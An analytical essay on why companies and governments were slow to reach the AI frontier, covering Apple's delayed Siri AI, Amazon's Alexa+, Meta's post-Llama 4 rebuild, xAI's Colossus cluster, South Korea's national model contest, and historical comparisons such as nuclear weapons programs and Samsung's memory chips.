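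Rockwell later described the delay as more of a choice. He said his team had a working version in 2025 that added to the original Siri, but it did not deliver the experience they wanted, so they "tore it to the ground" and rebuilt it (9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri's major iOS 27 overhaul took so long* has his full explanation). TechRadar's *'We tore it to the ground'* (2026) asks why such an experienced company hadn't known from the start what a real AI assistant would need. The incremental version may well have improved after Walker gave his figures. But Apple had planned to release it by spring 2025 and abandoned the design only after missing that date.

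### Apple buys a model and is late again

On January 12, 2026, Google (2026) and Apple announced that Apple would base its next generation of models on Gemini. Apple had judged Google's technology "the most capable foundation" for these models, a sign of how much Google had improved since Bard. The price was reportedly about $1 billion a year (The Express Tribune, *Apple partners with Google to power AI Siri using Gemini models*, 2026), which is less than 1% of Apple's annual profit. Citing a report in *The Information*, Tsai (2026) notes in *Gemini-Powered Siri Features Delayed* that Apple also got full access to Gemini in Google's data centers and could use it to train smaller models that run on a phone.

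A month later, Bloomberg's *Apple’s Latest Attempt to Launch New Siri Runs Into Snags* (2026) reported that problems in testing might delay the new Siri again. Apple had planned to release it in March, but some features might move to May and others to September. The delay held up other products, including a smart home display designed around the new Siri. Apple first planned to sell the display in spring 2025. Bloomberg's *Apple Postpones Smart Home Display Launch as It Waits for New AI* (2026) reports that Apple moved the launch to March 2026 and then to later that year.

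A weak model could have caused Apple's earlier failures, but it is a much less likely cause of these later delays, because Apple now had one of the best models in the world. This suggests that connecting a model to a user's data and apps was a large part of the difficulty. The evidence would be stronger if we knew how long Apple's engineers had worked with Gemini before the announcement.

Apple presented the rebuilt assistant as Siri AI in June 2026 (Apple, 2026). The Next Web's *Apple finally ships its AI do-over* (2026) reports that the assistant divides requests among models on the device, models on Apple's servers and a custom Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters. Apple released it on September 14, which was 27 months after the original announcement and 17 to 21 months after the dates Federighi had planned.

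Even then, Siri AI was a beta available only in English (Telecompaper, *Apple launches Siri AI into beta*, 2026). On October 26 Apple added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish. Tsai's *Siri AI Adds Languages* (2026) quotes the company's promise of four more languages by the end of the year, including Turkish and Vietnamese. Siri AI was still missing from iPhones in the European Union, and in June Apple had said it would not be available in China while the company worked through regulatory requirements. Regulation is at least part of the reason for both absences, so they are poor evidence about Apple's engineering.

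The delay seems to have done Apple very little harm. Its shares were close to record levels in June 2026, which Fortune (2026) attributes to strong iPhone sales and the agreement with Google. Google had mobilized its whole company when its main business was threatened, but Apple's customers kept buying phones, so it had time to keep trying.

### Amazon's Alexa+

Amazon's delay was about as long. In September 2023 it demonstrated a version of its Alexa assistant built on a large language model. It announced the product, Alexa+, in February 2025 and opened it to everyone in the United States a year later, more than 28 months after the demonstration.

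Amazon runs the world's largest cloud business, so it had plenty of compute. It had also invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Alexa+ uses Anthropic's Claude as well as Amazon's own Nova models. Neither a shortage of chips nor the lack of a good model convincingly explains the whole delay. Alexa+ also had to control the lights, timers and shopping lists that the old Alexa already handled dependably, and language models are less predictable than the fixed rules they replaced. Apple and Amazon both had trouble adding a new model to an old assistant that millions of people relied on. Two companies are a small sample, but their shared trouble suggests that part of Apple's delay came from the difficulty of the task rather than from unusually bad management.

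### Inability, caution and a decision to buy

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company can't build a product, is afraid to release it, or would rather pay a supplier for it. In all three cases the company has no product to show, and its executives talk about quality. Apple, for example, said in June 2025 that the work "needed more time to reach our high-quality bar" (Fortune, 2025).

Whether a company is unable to launch a product is clearest after it has committed to doing so. Google launched a chatbot within four months of deciding that it had to. Apple announced a product, advertised it, put a new leader in charge of it and still repeatedly missed its dates. A measured failure rate is also good evidence of inability, especially when it comes from an executive who would have preferred a lower one.

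Evidence that a company launched late out of caution should date from before the delay became embarrassing. Google's executives turned down requests to release Meena years before ChatGPT made that decision look bad. Walker's claim that competitors might have released such features "in this state or worse" came after Apple had missed its date, when it was convenient to say. He may have been right about the competitors, and caution can explain why Apple held the features back in 2025. But it can't explain why Apple promised them in 2024 and ran television commercials for them before they were finished.

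The timing of a contract can help show whether a company bought technology by choice or because it couldn't build its own. By the end of 2024, Apple had added ChatGPT to Siri for some requests while building the personal features itself, which looks like a deliberate division of labor. It chose Gemini as the basis for its own models only after its own attempt had failed, so that purchase is partly a sign of inability. Buying was still reasonable, because a company that sells phones does not need the best model in the world if it can rent one for 1% of its profits.

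Some facts fit more than one explanation. Apple's small purchases of AI chips, for example, could mean that it planned badly or that it never meant to compete at the frontier. Executives' later accounts tend to make a failure sound like a choice, and unnamed employees quoted in the press may hold grudges. Dated promises, measured results and contracts are more reliable evidence for a forecaster.

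On this evidence, Google was mainly cautious until late 2022, then needed another year or two to fix a model that was behind its competitors'. Apple could not get its own product to work, then bought the model while it rebuilt the rest. Amazon both bought and built models, and the public record is less clear about how much of its delay was due to caution.

### A late launch as evidence about the long run

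In February 2023, Google's chips, researchers and profits would have been a better guide to its position in AI three years later than Bard, which could easily have led a forecaster to conclude that Google had lost its place. But in early 2022, a forecaster relying on those same resources would have wrongly expected Google to have the best chatbot the following year. Google's weak execution was a useful guide only to the next year or two, because the company had the time and money to reorganize.

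A late product should therefore move a long-range forecast only a little. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 40% of the companies that will be at the frontier in three years launch their first product late, and that 60% of the companies that won't be there do. The likelihood ratio is 40/60, or about 0.67, which would lower a probability of 50% to 40%. The ratio should be closer to 1 if the forecaster learns that the company had a working model and held it back, and lower if the company committed fully and still couldn't make the product work.

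Google's recovery is also only one case, and an unusual one. In the industry Henderson and Clark studied, the established leader lost its position in each of the four changes. Those companies were much smaller than Google and had no search business to fund years of mistakes. Google already had its own chips, two of the world's best AI laboratories and a business that kept growing while it caught up. Meta and xAI have tried to assemble comparable resources in a year or two, and forecasters should be slower to assume that they will recover from late or disappointing models as Google did. Apple has released its assistant, but the assistant uses a rival's model, so Apple's recovery as a phone seller is little evidence that it could reach the AI frontier itself.

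## Buying a way to the frontier at Meta, xAI and in South Korea

Three programs have tried to buy quickly what Google built over a decade. Meta hired researchers at extraordinary pay, xAI built one of the world's largest computing clusters, and the South Korean government paid several teams to compete for its support. Each also spent money on other things, but their priorities differed enough to give some idea of what can be bought quickly.

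### Does skill move with people?

A company that hires a rival's best researchers is betting that they will do as well in their new jobs. In *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004) tested this idea on Wall Street by following 1,052 star stock analysts at 78 investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Stars were those whom *Institutional Investor* magazine ranked among the best analysts covering an industry, using scores from professional investors. Analysts who change banks usually stay in the same city, cover the same industry and serve the same clients, so a change in their performance should mostly reflect the change of employer.

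Analysts' performance fell by about 20% on average after they changed firms and had not recovered five years later. The fall was largest for those who left one of the six biggest banks for a smaller one. Those who moved between similar banks did worse for two years, then caught up with the analysts who had stayed. In a later article, *Can They Take It With Them?*, Groysberg, Lee and Nanda report no significant decline among analysts who moved to a stronger firm or brought colleagues with them.

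Banks tend to hire people at their peak, so some decline is likely even if employers make no difference. But then the scores of analysts who moved to stronger banks should have fallen too. A better objection is that the scores come from clients. A big bank has more salespeople to promote its analysts' work, so part of the fall may reflect lost publicity rather than lost skill.

Publicity can't affect whether a patient survives surgery. Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano studied 38,577 heart bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals in Pennsylvania, where many surgeons worked at more than one hospital. A surgeon's patients were less likely to die at a hospital where he had recently done more operations, after adjustment for how ill they were. His operations at other hospitals made no significant difference. His familiarity with particular colleagues and equipment can probably explain this,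 since he takes his general skill with him from one hospital to the next.

How much people's performance drops when they change employers also depends on the job. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When ‘Stars’ Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?* compares positions in American football. Star wide receivers, who depend on a teammate's passes, got worse after changing teams, while punters, who kick the ball mostly alone, did not. A researcher on a large training run has more in common with a receiver, because the work depends on colleagues.

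Whole hiring campaigns have failed too. In 1987 Prudential Securities set out to become a top investment bank within about four years. It hired 30 senior bankers and 12 star analysts in five months and didn't tie their pay to results. Losses soon forced it to stop, and it fired a quarter of the stars. Groysberg and colleagues describe similar failures at two British-owned banks, but they chose these cases to illustrate their argument and didn't count the campaigns that worked. Newer research by John Mawdsley and colleagues, summarized in HEC Paris' *Research: Hiring a Superstar Can Backfire*, suggests that stars do better when they join a group that is already strong.

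New staff also take time from the people already there. In 1975 the computer scientist Fred Brooks wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later. *Brooks's law* explains that newcomers must first learn about the work others have done.

Suppose ten engineers have two months of work left, and their manager adds five more. For two months the newcomers produce nothing, and each takes up half the time of an experienced engineer. The team completes 15 person-months of work in that time instead of 20, and finishes about ten days late. With three months of work left, adding the same five people doesn't change the finishing date. With four months left, the team finishes about ten days early.

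The evidence for Brooks's law is mixed. QSM's *An Empirical Examination of Brooks' Law* found, in a database of software projects, that large teams on big projects did not take notably longer than average, but that cost and quality suffered. Communications of the ACM (2019) points out that the law only concerns projects that are already late, so it is a poor argument against hiring at the start. Managers often ignore the law. *Brooks' Law Repealed?* (1999), by the software engineer Steve McConnell, cites a British study in which about half the managers of projects far over schedule or budget tried to rescue them by adding staff.

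An AI lab that buys talent should therefore do best if it hires people who already work together, gives them at least as much compute as they had before, and lets them start something new. Meta did much of this.

### Meta rebuilds after Llama 4

Meta released the first models of its Llama 4 family in April 2025. An unreleased version of one of them, Maverick, which Meta had tuned for conversation, reached second place on the Arena leaderboard. The public version ranked far lower. Meta also announced a much larger model, Behemoth, but never released it.

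A shortage of chips doesn't easily explain this. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had said the company would have compute equal to almost 600,000 H100s by the end of 2024, though Meta also needed chips for advertising and recommendations.

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. At the end of that month Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, a new organization led by Wang. Sam Altman said Meta had offered OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees only a few senior people could get such terms.

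Some recruits came as a group, including three researchers who had set up OpenAI's Zurich office. A few other recruits left within weeks. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI units but spared the small team building the new models, which was nearly the opposite of adding people to a late project.

The time from reorganization to result depends on which event counts as the start.

| Starting point | Months to Muse Spark (April 8, 2026) | Months to Muse Wonder (October 12, 2026) |
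|---|---|---|
| Scale AI deal, mid-June 2025 | 10 | 16 |
| New lab announced, June 30, 2025 | 9 | 15 |
| Start of the overhaul by Meta's account, August 2025 | 8 | 14 |

Meta was quick, whichever of these dates is used. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave the new model a score of 52, against 18 for Llama 4 Maverick. Google, by comparison, took ten months from merging its labs to releasing a model roughly level with GPT-4.

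The star analysts who moved between similar banks needed two years to recover, so Meta's recruits did better than that study would predict. One reason may be that Meta rebuilt its software "from first principles", so the newcomers could build a system like those they knew instead of learning one that other people had designed. They also joined a company with a very large supply of chips, which makes them more like analysts who moved to a stronger bank.

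This before-and-after comparison is useful because Meta had plenty of chips both times, although its compute was also growing. But Meta changed its people and its organization in the same summer, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. If the recruits would have done equally well in the old organization, Meta bought talent, which is an input. If they needed the new one, part of the improvement was in execution.

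Meta's new lab is less than a year and a half old, so it is also too early to know whether the team will last. About 36% of the star analysts left their new banks within three years, and another 29% left in the next two years.

### Meta's frontier claim and the independent scores

In October 2026, Wang called Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full "true frontier models". The supporting results were Meta's own, and Fried noted that independent testing still had to confirm them. The table compares Meta's scores on the Artificial Analysis index with the best score by any developer at about the same time. The rows come from different versions of the index, so only the gaps within each row are meaningful.

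| Date (2026) | Meta's model | Its score | Best score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | 60 | 9 |
| Early September | Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | 66 | 4 |
| September, version 4.3 | Muse Spark 1.3 | 48 | 53 | 5 |
| October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | 58 | 2 |
| November, version 5 | Muse Wonder | 44 | 65 | 21 |

Meta was catching up steadily until October. *Muse Spark 1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Meta drew level in July with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. The Meta model that scored 62 in September was available only to selected partners, while the public version scored 61. Both were about three months behind Claude Fable 5, which scored 62 on the same version of Artificial Analysis' index.

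*Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reported the October results. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 in them, as it did on version 4.3, so they probably come from that version. No model scored above 53 when Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.3 in September, so Muse Wonder Full was less than six weeks behind the first model to reach 56. Meta had reached the frontier on this index.

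Meta's models look much worse on version 5 of the index. Comparing Muse Wonder directly with the stronger Muse Wonder Full would be unfair, but Muse Spark 1.3 was tested on both versions. Its score fell from 48 on version 4.3 to 37 on version 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3*, while GPT-6 Astra's rose from 53 to 57. If Muse Wonder Full also lost 11 points, it would score about 45, 20 points behind the leader.

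Meta may have trained its models too narrowly for the older tests. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) traces the largest part of that model's improvement to a single test of banking tasks. Meta's score on that test rose in a month from 35% to 52%, the highest of any model. We would expect such a jump if Meta had trained the model on similar tasks, though it could also come from a real improvement in handling long procedures. Meta's models may also be weaker at some of the work the new tests cover.

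A published version 5 score for Muse Wonder Full would help settle this. A score in the high fifties would support Wang's claim, while one near 45 would suggest that Meta learned to do well on the old tests faster than it learned to build a generally capable model.

### xAI builds a cluster in four months

Elon Musk and eleven others founded xAI in 2023. The next year, the company turned a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a cluster called Colossus. Installing the first 100,000 Nvidia chips took 122 days, and doubling that number took another 92. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said a project of this size would normally take about four years, including three for planning.

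At first, this seemed enough to reach the frontier. Grok 4 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index on its release in July 2025, a little over two years after xAI began, and held it for about a month. OpenAI's GPT-5 then overtook it, even though xAI had used several times as much training compute. By spring 2026, Grok 4.3 Beta was about eight months behind the leader, according to Epoch AI's figures.

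Half of xAI's twelve founders had left by February 2026, when SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took it over. In March, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was being rebuilt (Pearl, 2026, *Not 'Used to Losing'*). Pearl also cites a Bloomberg report that xAI's staff frequently used Anthropic's Claude for programming.

Musk then bought Cursor, which makes a popular AI programming tool, to supply what xAI lacked. In April SpaceX formed a partnership with the company and got an option to buy it, and in August it completed the purchase for $60 billion. At about that time, according to a report in *The Information* based on five unnamed insiders, Musk told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind" and that he wasn't used to losing. Pearl adds that 45 of Cursor's employees had left since April, although it had hired enough people to grow overall.

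xAI, which SpaceX had renamed SpaceXAI in July, had already closed much of the gap in general capability scores. Grok 4.6, released on August 12, scored 61, one point below Claude Fable 5, which was then about two months old. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reports that the company attributes the improvement over Grok 4.5 partly to longer training, an AI-generated dataset and "high-quality engineering data". Some of that data may have come from Cursor, since the two companies' partnership was four months old.

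### Whether skill in construction carries over to research

Building a data center quickly is an achievement of execution that few organizations could have matched. But money and urgency help much more when the plan is already known to be sound, as it was here. The builders knew what they had to produce, could divide the work among many crews, and found out within hours whether a rack of chips had power and cooling. Researchers have to choose among methods that may not work, and they may wait months to find out.

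Colossus helped xAI's research by giving it more compute than most rivals had, but compute could not stop founders from leaving or determine which data to train on. Grok 4's brief lead fits this account, because a very large training run can make up for weaker methods until others train large models too.

Anthropic's use of xAI's compute is another sign that chips were not xAI's main problem. If more experiments would have moved Grok much closer to the frontier, renting capacity to the leading developer would have been a serious mistake. But xAI may have rented out older chips that it no longer wanted for research, and SpaceX may have needed the income.

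xAI's recovery in the summer of 2026 is the best evidence on the other side. Musk admitted the failure in March, and within five months his company had a model near the top of the index. Musk's willingness to tear something down and start again may carry over from rockets and factories to AI. xAI may also have recovered because Cursor gave it data and experienced programmers, or its position in the spring may never have been as bad as it looked. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Grok 4.3 Beta included lags as short as two to three months.

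### South Korea's national competition

South Korea had much less money and a more complicated aim. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) describes a project the government launched in June 2025 to develop a national AI model with at least 95% of the performance of the leading models. The government chose five teams, planned to remove the weakest in stages, and gave those that remained access to Nvidia chips.

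Unlike Soviet computing, this design withdraws support from teams that do badly, so the state is less likely to create a soft budget constraint. But elimination only helps if the rules keep the teams most likely to reach the goal.

In January 2026 the Ministry of Science and ICT removed Naver Cloud and NC AI. It ruled out Naver Cloud partly because its model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen, which broke the rule that the models had to be independent. The ministry then changed its original plan to let another team enter, and chose Motif Technologies, a start-up with a small research staff.

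In August the ministry removed Motif too, although Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, the highest of the four models. Upstage scored 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG AI Research 31 (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The ministry itself described Motif 3 as the best model from any country outside the United States and China.

The second round had 100 points: 40 for benchmarks, 35 for expert assessments and 25 for users' ratings. Of the 40 benchmark points, 25 depended on the Artificial Analysis index and 15 on a Korean government agency's tests. Motif complained that its 16-point lead over LG on the index had shrunk to about four points in the contest, which would happen if the ministry multiplied each index score by 0.25.

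| Model or team | Index score | Points out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Motif | 47 | 11.75 |
| Upstage | 37 | 9.25 |
| SK Telecom | 35 | 8.75 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 7.75 |
| A model level with Claude Fable 5 in July | 60 | 15.00 |

By this formula, LG would have gained only 7.25 points out of 100 by matching the best model in the world. The Korean agency's tests probably did little to separate the teams, because the average score on them was close to the maximum. The four teams averaged 22.5 benchmark points. The index would account for about 9.4 of those, which leaves about 13.1 out of 15 for the Korean tests.

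The other categories could easily outweigh Motif's lead. The best and worst teams were 2.4 points apart in the expert assessments and 5 points apart in the users' ratings (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Ryu Je-myung, the vice-minister in charge, said Motif had outstanding technology but scored somewhat lower on usability and practical application.

The ministry defended its rules by saying that the project was meant to produce models people would use, and that it had agreed on the criteria with the companies and published them. It had also looked into suspicions that a team had tuned its model to the benchmarks. 안 (2026) reported in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* that Artificial Analysis told the ministry it had found no evidence of systematic memorization or overfitting. This makes Motif's high score harder to dismiss.

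The ministry's defence is reasonable for a project about use. SK Telecom already had large commercial deployments, and Upstage had connected its model to a major Korean web portal. But the rules are poorly suited to the 95% target. Motif also asked whether the users knew which company made each model, because a familiar name could have affected their ratings. The ministry has not published each team's scores, so outsiders can't tell which points decided the result.

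Soon after Motif objected, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, questioned whether an evaluation system set up a year and a half earlier was still valid. The project has still moved on to a third round with the three remaining teams.

### Funding or selection rules

The teams had very little compute by frontier standards. The ministry promised about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for the second half of 2026, up from around 768, and put the cost of renting them for six months at 40 billion won (about $30 million) per team. Each team probably gets 1,000 chips, because that implies a price of roughly $7 per chip-hour, which is much closer to normal than the $20 or so implied if the teams share them.

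A thousand B200s are about as fast as 2,250 H100s, while OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100s' worth of chips at the end of 2025, some 750 times as many. If a team ran its thousand B200s at 40% of their peak speed for six months and did no experiments, it could use about 1.4 × 10^25 operations to train a model. That is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The companies could also add chips of their own.

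Funding was therefore the tighter limit on how close any of the teams could get to the leaders. Even Motif had only about three-quarters of the leading score. The 95% target was also strict. In early September, 95% of the best score was 62.7, so Muse Spark 1.3, at 62, would have just missed it despite Meta's resources and a lag of only three months.

The project lost its best chance of narrowing the gap because of its selection rules. GPT-5.4 had passed Motif's score by March, so Motif was at least five months behind in August. The three remaining teams were probably at least eight months behind, because they scored well below Meta's first Muse Spark on a comparable version of the index, and Epoch AI rated that version of Muse Spark level with a model from December 2025. Motif led even though LG and SK Telecom are far larger companies, which shows how much results can vary among teams with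 similar state support.

Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reports that the government plans to start a separate frontier program in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion. That would fund the current chip support for three teams for nearly twenty years. The existing project is due to choose two finalists in February. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public agencies to prefer a frontier model once one exists, and doubts the existing project is still needed.

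Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, doubt that more than a handful of states can train models at the leaders' pace. They cite estimates that the cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that two countries control about 90% of the relevant computing power. At that rate of cost growth, a fixed budget would buy at most half as much at the frontier after a year's delay.

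But South Korea's new budget may be large enough for the training itself. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million H100-hours at 40% of peak speed, which would cost around $200 million at $3 an hour. The program could afford several such runs. Experiments and experienced researchers would probably take most of the money. How the government chooses and organizes its teams would matter more than it did with $30 million worth of chips.

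Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University raised a more basic problem when he told Lee that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". A program that fixes its target and team early may reach that target and still be a year behind.

### How much lag each program closed

One rough way to compare the programs is by how much lag each follower closes in a year. Llama 4's lag is a guess, but seven to ten months is a reasonable range, because OpenAI's first reasoning model, released seven months earlier, was probably already better.

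| Program | Earlier lag | Later lag | Lag closed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7–10 months, April 2025 | 3 months, September 2026 | about 3 to 5 months |
| xAI | none, July 2025 | 2 months, August 2026 | about −2 months |
| South Korea, Motif | unknown | at least 5 months, August 2026 | unknown |
| South Korea, surviving teams | unknown | probably at least 8 months, August 2026 | unknown |

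A follower that closes three to five months of lag in a year makes 15 to 17 months of the leader's progress in 12 months, which is 25–40% faster. Meta did this while the leaders were speeding up. Catching up becomes harder near the frontier, where a follower has less published work to copy.

xAI's negative figure hides two very different periods. It lost about eight months of ground between July 2025 and the following spring, then made up about six by August. A forecaster who looked at xAI only in the spring would have seen a failed program, and one who looked only in July 2025 would have seen a triumph. The South Korean ministry says its teams' gap to the best models narrowed between the first and second rounds, but it did not express the change in months.

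We can't use these cases to separate the effects of buying people, compute and competition, because Meta also bought chips, xAI also hired researchers, and the amounts differ enormously. Cursor alone cost about 17 times South Korea's planned frontier budget. The cases are also famous, and a random sample of well-funded programs would probably include more forgotten ones.

Three cases are also too few to estimate the next program's odds precisely. Meta and xAI were within six months of the leader on the indexes of summer 2026, and South Korea's surviving teams probably were not. A forecaster who started out thinking every success rate equally likely would estimate 60% after two successes in three, but anything from 19% to 93% would still be plausible. If version 5 is the better measure and Meta is more than six months behind on it, the estimate drops to 40%.

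## Programs that did catch up and what they say about the odds

Adding other famous cases to Meta, xAI and South Korea may make an estimate of the odds less accurate. HSMC, the Ryad computers and Intel's 10-nanometer process are well known because they went badly. A forecaster who relies on such cases will overestimate how often catch-up programs fail, and may also misjudge why they fail.

### What happens when every case is a failure

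Choosing cases by how they turned out is called selection on the outcome. Suppose a researcher studies 20 failed programs, lists the features they shared and ranks those features by how often they occur. The numbers here are invented.

| Feature | Failures that had it | Successes that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a major deadline | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Depended on foreign technology | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
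| Leader overruled the engineers | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

A forecaster who looks only at the failed programs would rank missed deadlines first and overruled engineers last. Including the successful programs reverses that order. Missed deadlines are almost equally common in both groups, and foreign technology is more common among the successes. Whether engineers were overruled is the only feature that separates the two groups.

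Selection bias can hide a real cause as well as make a false one look real. Journalists rarely write about failed programs that had no money, so nearly all the famous failures were well funded, which makes money look useless.

Studying only successes is no better. Scholars who studied fast-growing economies such as South Korea and Taiwan had concluded that repressing labor unions helped growth. In 1990, the political scientist Barbara Geddes compared a much larger set of developing countries and found almost no relationship between union repression and growth.

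Estimating a usable base rate requires a list of every serious attempt, including the forgotten ones. Nuclear weapons programs come closest to having such a list, because few states have tried to build the weapons, and spies and historians have investigated each attempt.

### Seventeen attempts to build a bomb

Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), counts 17 states that decided to build a nuclear bomb and launched a dedicated project, leaving out states that only explored the idea. He counts a project as a success when the state carries out its first successful test or, in rare cases, puts untested weapons into service.

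| | Started before 1970 | Started 1970–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 7 | 10 |
| Successes | 7 | 3 |
| Average time to success | about 7 years | about 17 years |

The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel and India ran the early projects. Of the later ones, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea succeeded. Libya, South Korea, Yugoslavia, Brazil, Iraq and Syria did not, and Hymans classed Iran as undecided.

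The decline is unlikely to be due to chance. If projects in both periods had been equally likely to succeed, the probability that all seven projects without a bomb would fall in the later group would be only about 1 in 160. The average of 17 years is much less reliable because it comes from three very different projects: South Africa took about 5 years, Pakistan 18 and North Korea 29.

Even this list shows how failed programs can go uncounted. Hymans took most of his classifications from two other political scientists, Sonali Singh and Christopher Way, who had classified Yugoslavia's 1970s project as merely exploratory. Hymans thinks they did so because the project came to nothing, although President Tito had directly ordered a bomb. A forecaster who likewise decides in hindsight that failed AI programs weren't serious attempts will find a very high success rate.

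### Management as the explanation

Hymans thinks the later projects failed mainly because of bad management. Scientists and engineers work well on a bomb when leaders give them ample resources, let them control their own work and win their commitment, usually through national pride. Borrowing from the sociologist Max Weber, he distinguishes states with "legal-rational" institutions, which deter politicians from overruling technical staff, from "neopatrimonial" states, where little stops one powerful man from giving arbitrary orders or promoting flatterers. Most of the early projects, unlike most of the later ones, took place in developed countries with legal-rational institutions.

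China looks like an exception. It tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after it began and three years ahead of its target. Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), credits General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and shielded his experts from Mao Zedong's politics. Nie liked to say, "I'm willing to serve the experts and their work." Two years after the test, Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, which sent leading scientists to work on farms and badly set back China's nuclear submarine project. Hymans argues that a merely competent manager would have run out of time. If he is right, execution decided the result, but a forecaster in 1955 would have had to know how good Nie was to predict it.

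Iraq spent roughly a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced only tiny amounts of enriched uranium. Hymans blames distrustful and domineering leaders. Gaurav Kampani, a reviewer in McAllister, Chase and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (2013), replies that Saddam Hussein left his scientists largely alone from 1981 to 1987, but they still had little to show for it. The project's scientific head insisted on an unproven approach to enrichment and kept his teams from sharing information. This was also bad management, but by a scientist rather than the dictator. Kampani also asks why the same state succeeded with missiles and chemical weapons.

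Hymans answers that institutions create tendencies and that exceptional people can overcome them. This is reasonable, but it makes his theory hard to refute, because he can credit a success in a badly governed state to a gifted manager and blame a failure on the state's institutions.

### Sanctions, intent and difficulty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, exactly when the success rate drops. Hymans doubts that it caused much of the drop, because the treaty's inspections and export bans were weak for the first two decades. Inspectors and Western intelligence services missed Iraq's huge nuclear weapons project until after the 1991 Gulf War.

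But foreign governments also stopped projects in other ways. American pressure ended South Korea's in the 1970s, the Gulf War ended Iraq's, and Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007. Excluding those three, 3 of the remaining 7 later projects succeeded, or 43% instead of 30%. Some of the decline is therefore due to outside interference, which early projects seldom faced.

Some leaders may also have wanted the bomb less than others. Matthew Fuhrmann, another reviewer in the roundtable, points out that the United States built its bomb during a world war, while Brazil's need for one faded as its region became safer. Weak intent probably explains Brazil's failure to build a bomb better than it explains Iraq's. Hymans tried to allow for differences in intent by counting only dedicated projects, and he notes that Mao's passion for the bomb both helped and endangered the Chinese program.

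On technical grounds, later projects should have succeeded more often, since they could use published science and most of their governments had run a research reactor before starting. But the strongest industrial countries went first. Hymans replies that the states that failed had higher average incomes per person than those that succeeded. Income is a poor measure of industrial strength, though, because oil made Libya and Iraq richer without giving them experienced engineering companies.

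Weak industry and bad management often occur in the same states, so 17 cases are too few to separate their effects. The reviewers accept that management mattered, but Fuhrmann seems right that Hymans can't show how much.

### The Soviet bomb and its spies

The Soviet project was the second fastest on the list, and it was run by a state with very few limits on its ruler. It became a top priority in August 1945, when Stalin put Lavrenty Beria, the former head of the secret police, in charge. Igor Kurchatov, a physicist, led the scientific work. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. A month earlier, American intelligence had put the most probable date at mid-1953.

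Spies helped the Soviet project a great deal. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and Beria insisted on copying that design because it was known to work. The historian David Holloway cites estimates that, without such intelligence, the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952. The project would then have taken six or seven years, about as long as Britain's and France's.

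Espionage therefore saved perhaps two or three years but doesn't explain the Soviet program's success. Soviet engineers still had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium, and in 1951 they tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design. They had the absorptive capacity to use what Fuchs gave them. Hymans adds that even under Stalin the scientists kept a good deal of control over technical decisions.

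Forecasters can't use the success rate of nuclear programs directly as the odds for an AI lab. A bomb that matched the 1945 design still counted as a success decades later, so North Korea could take 29 years and succeed. An AI lab has to come within six months of models that keep improving. However, it can hire people, read published research and rent computing power, while a bomb project has to develop much of what it needs in secret. The nuclear record is better evidence that determined followers often succeed at a fixed task than of how many will reach a moving frontier.

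### Samsung and TSMC

Samsung and TSMC caught up with a moving frontier. Samsung had been making simple chips since the 1970s when it decided in 1983 to enter the memory chip market. It licensed a 64-kilobit chip design from the American company Micron and manufacturing technology from Japan's Sharp, and had a working chip within the year. Lags in the table are approximate.

| Memory generation | Samsung's first working chip | Samsung's lag |
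|---|---|---|
| 64 kilobits | 1983 | 4 years |
| 1 megabit | 1986 | 1 to 2 years |
| 4 megabits | 1988 | 6 months |
| 16 megabits | 1990 | about level |
| 64 megabits | 1992 | ahead |

Samsung cut its lag by more than eight months a year between 1983 and 1988. Its license for Micron's design only got it started, because the design was soon obsolete. Samsung hired Korean engineers who had worked for American chipmakers and had a team in California compete with one in Korea. For the 4-megabit chip, it developed two ways of building the memory cell, then dropped one.

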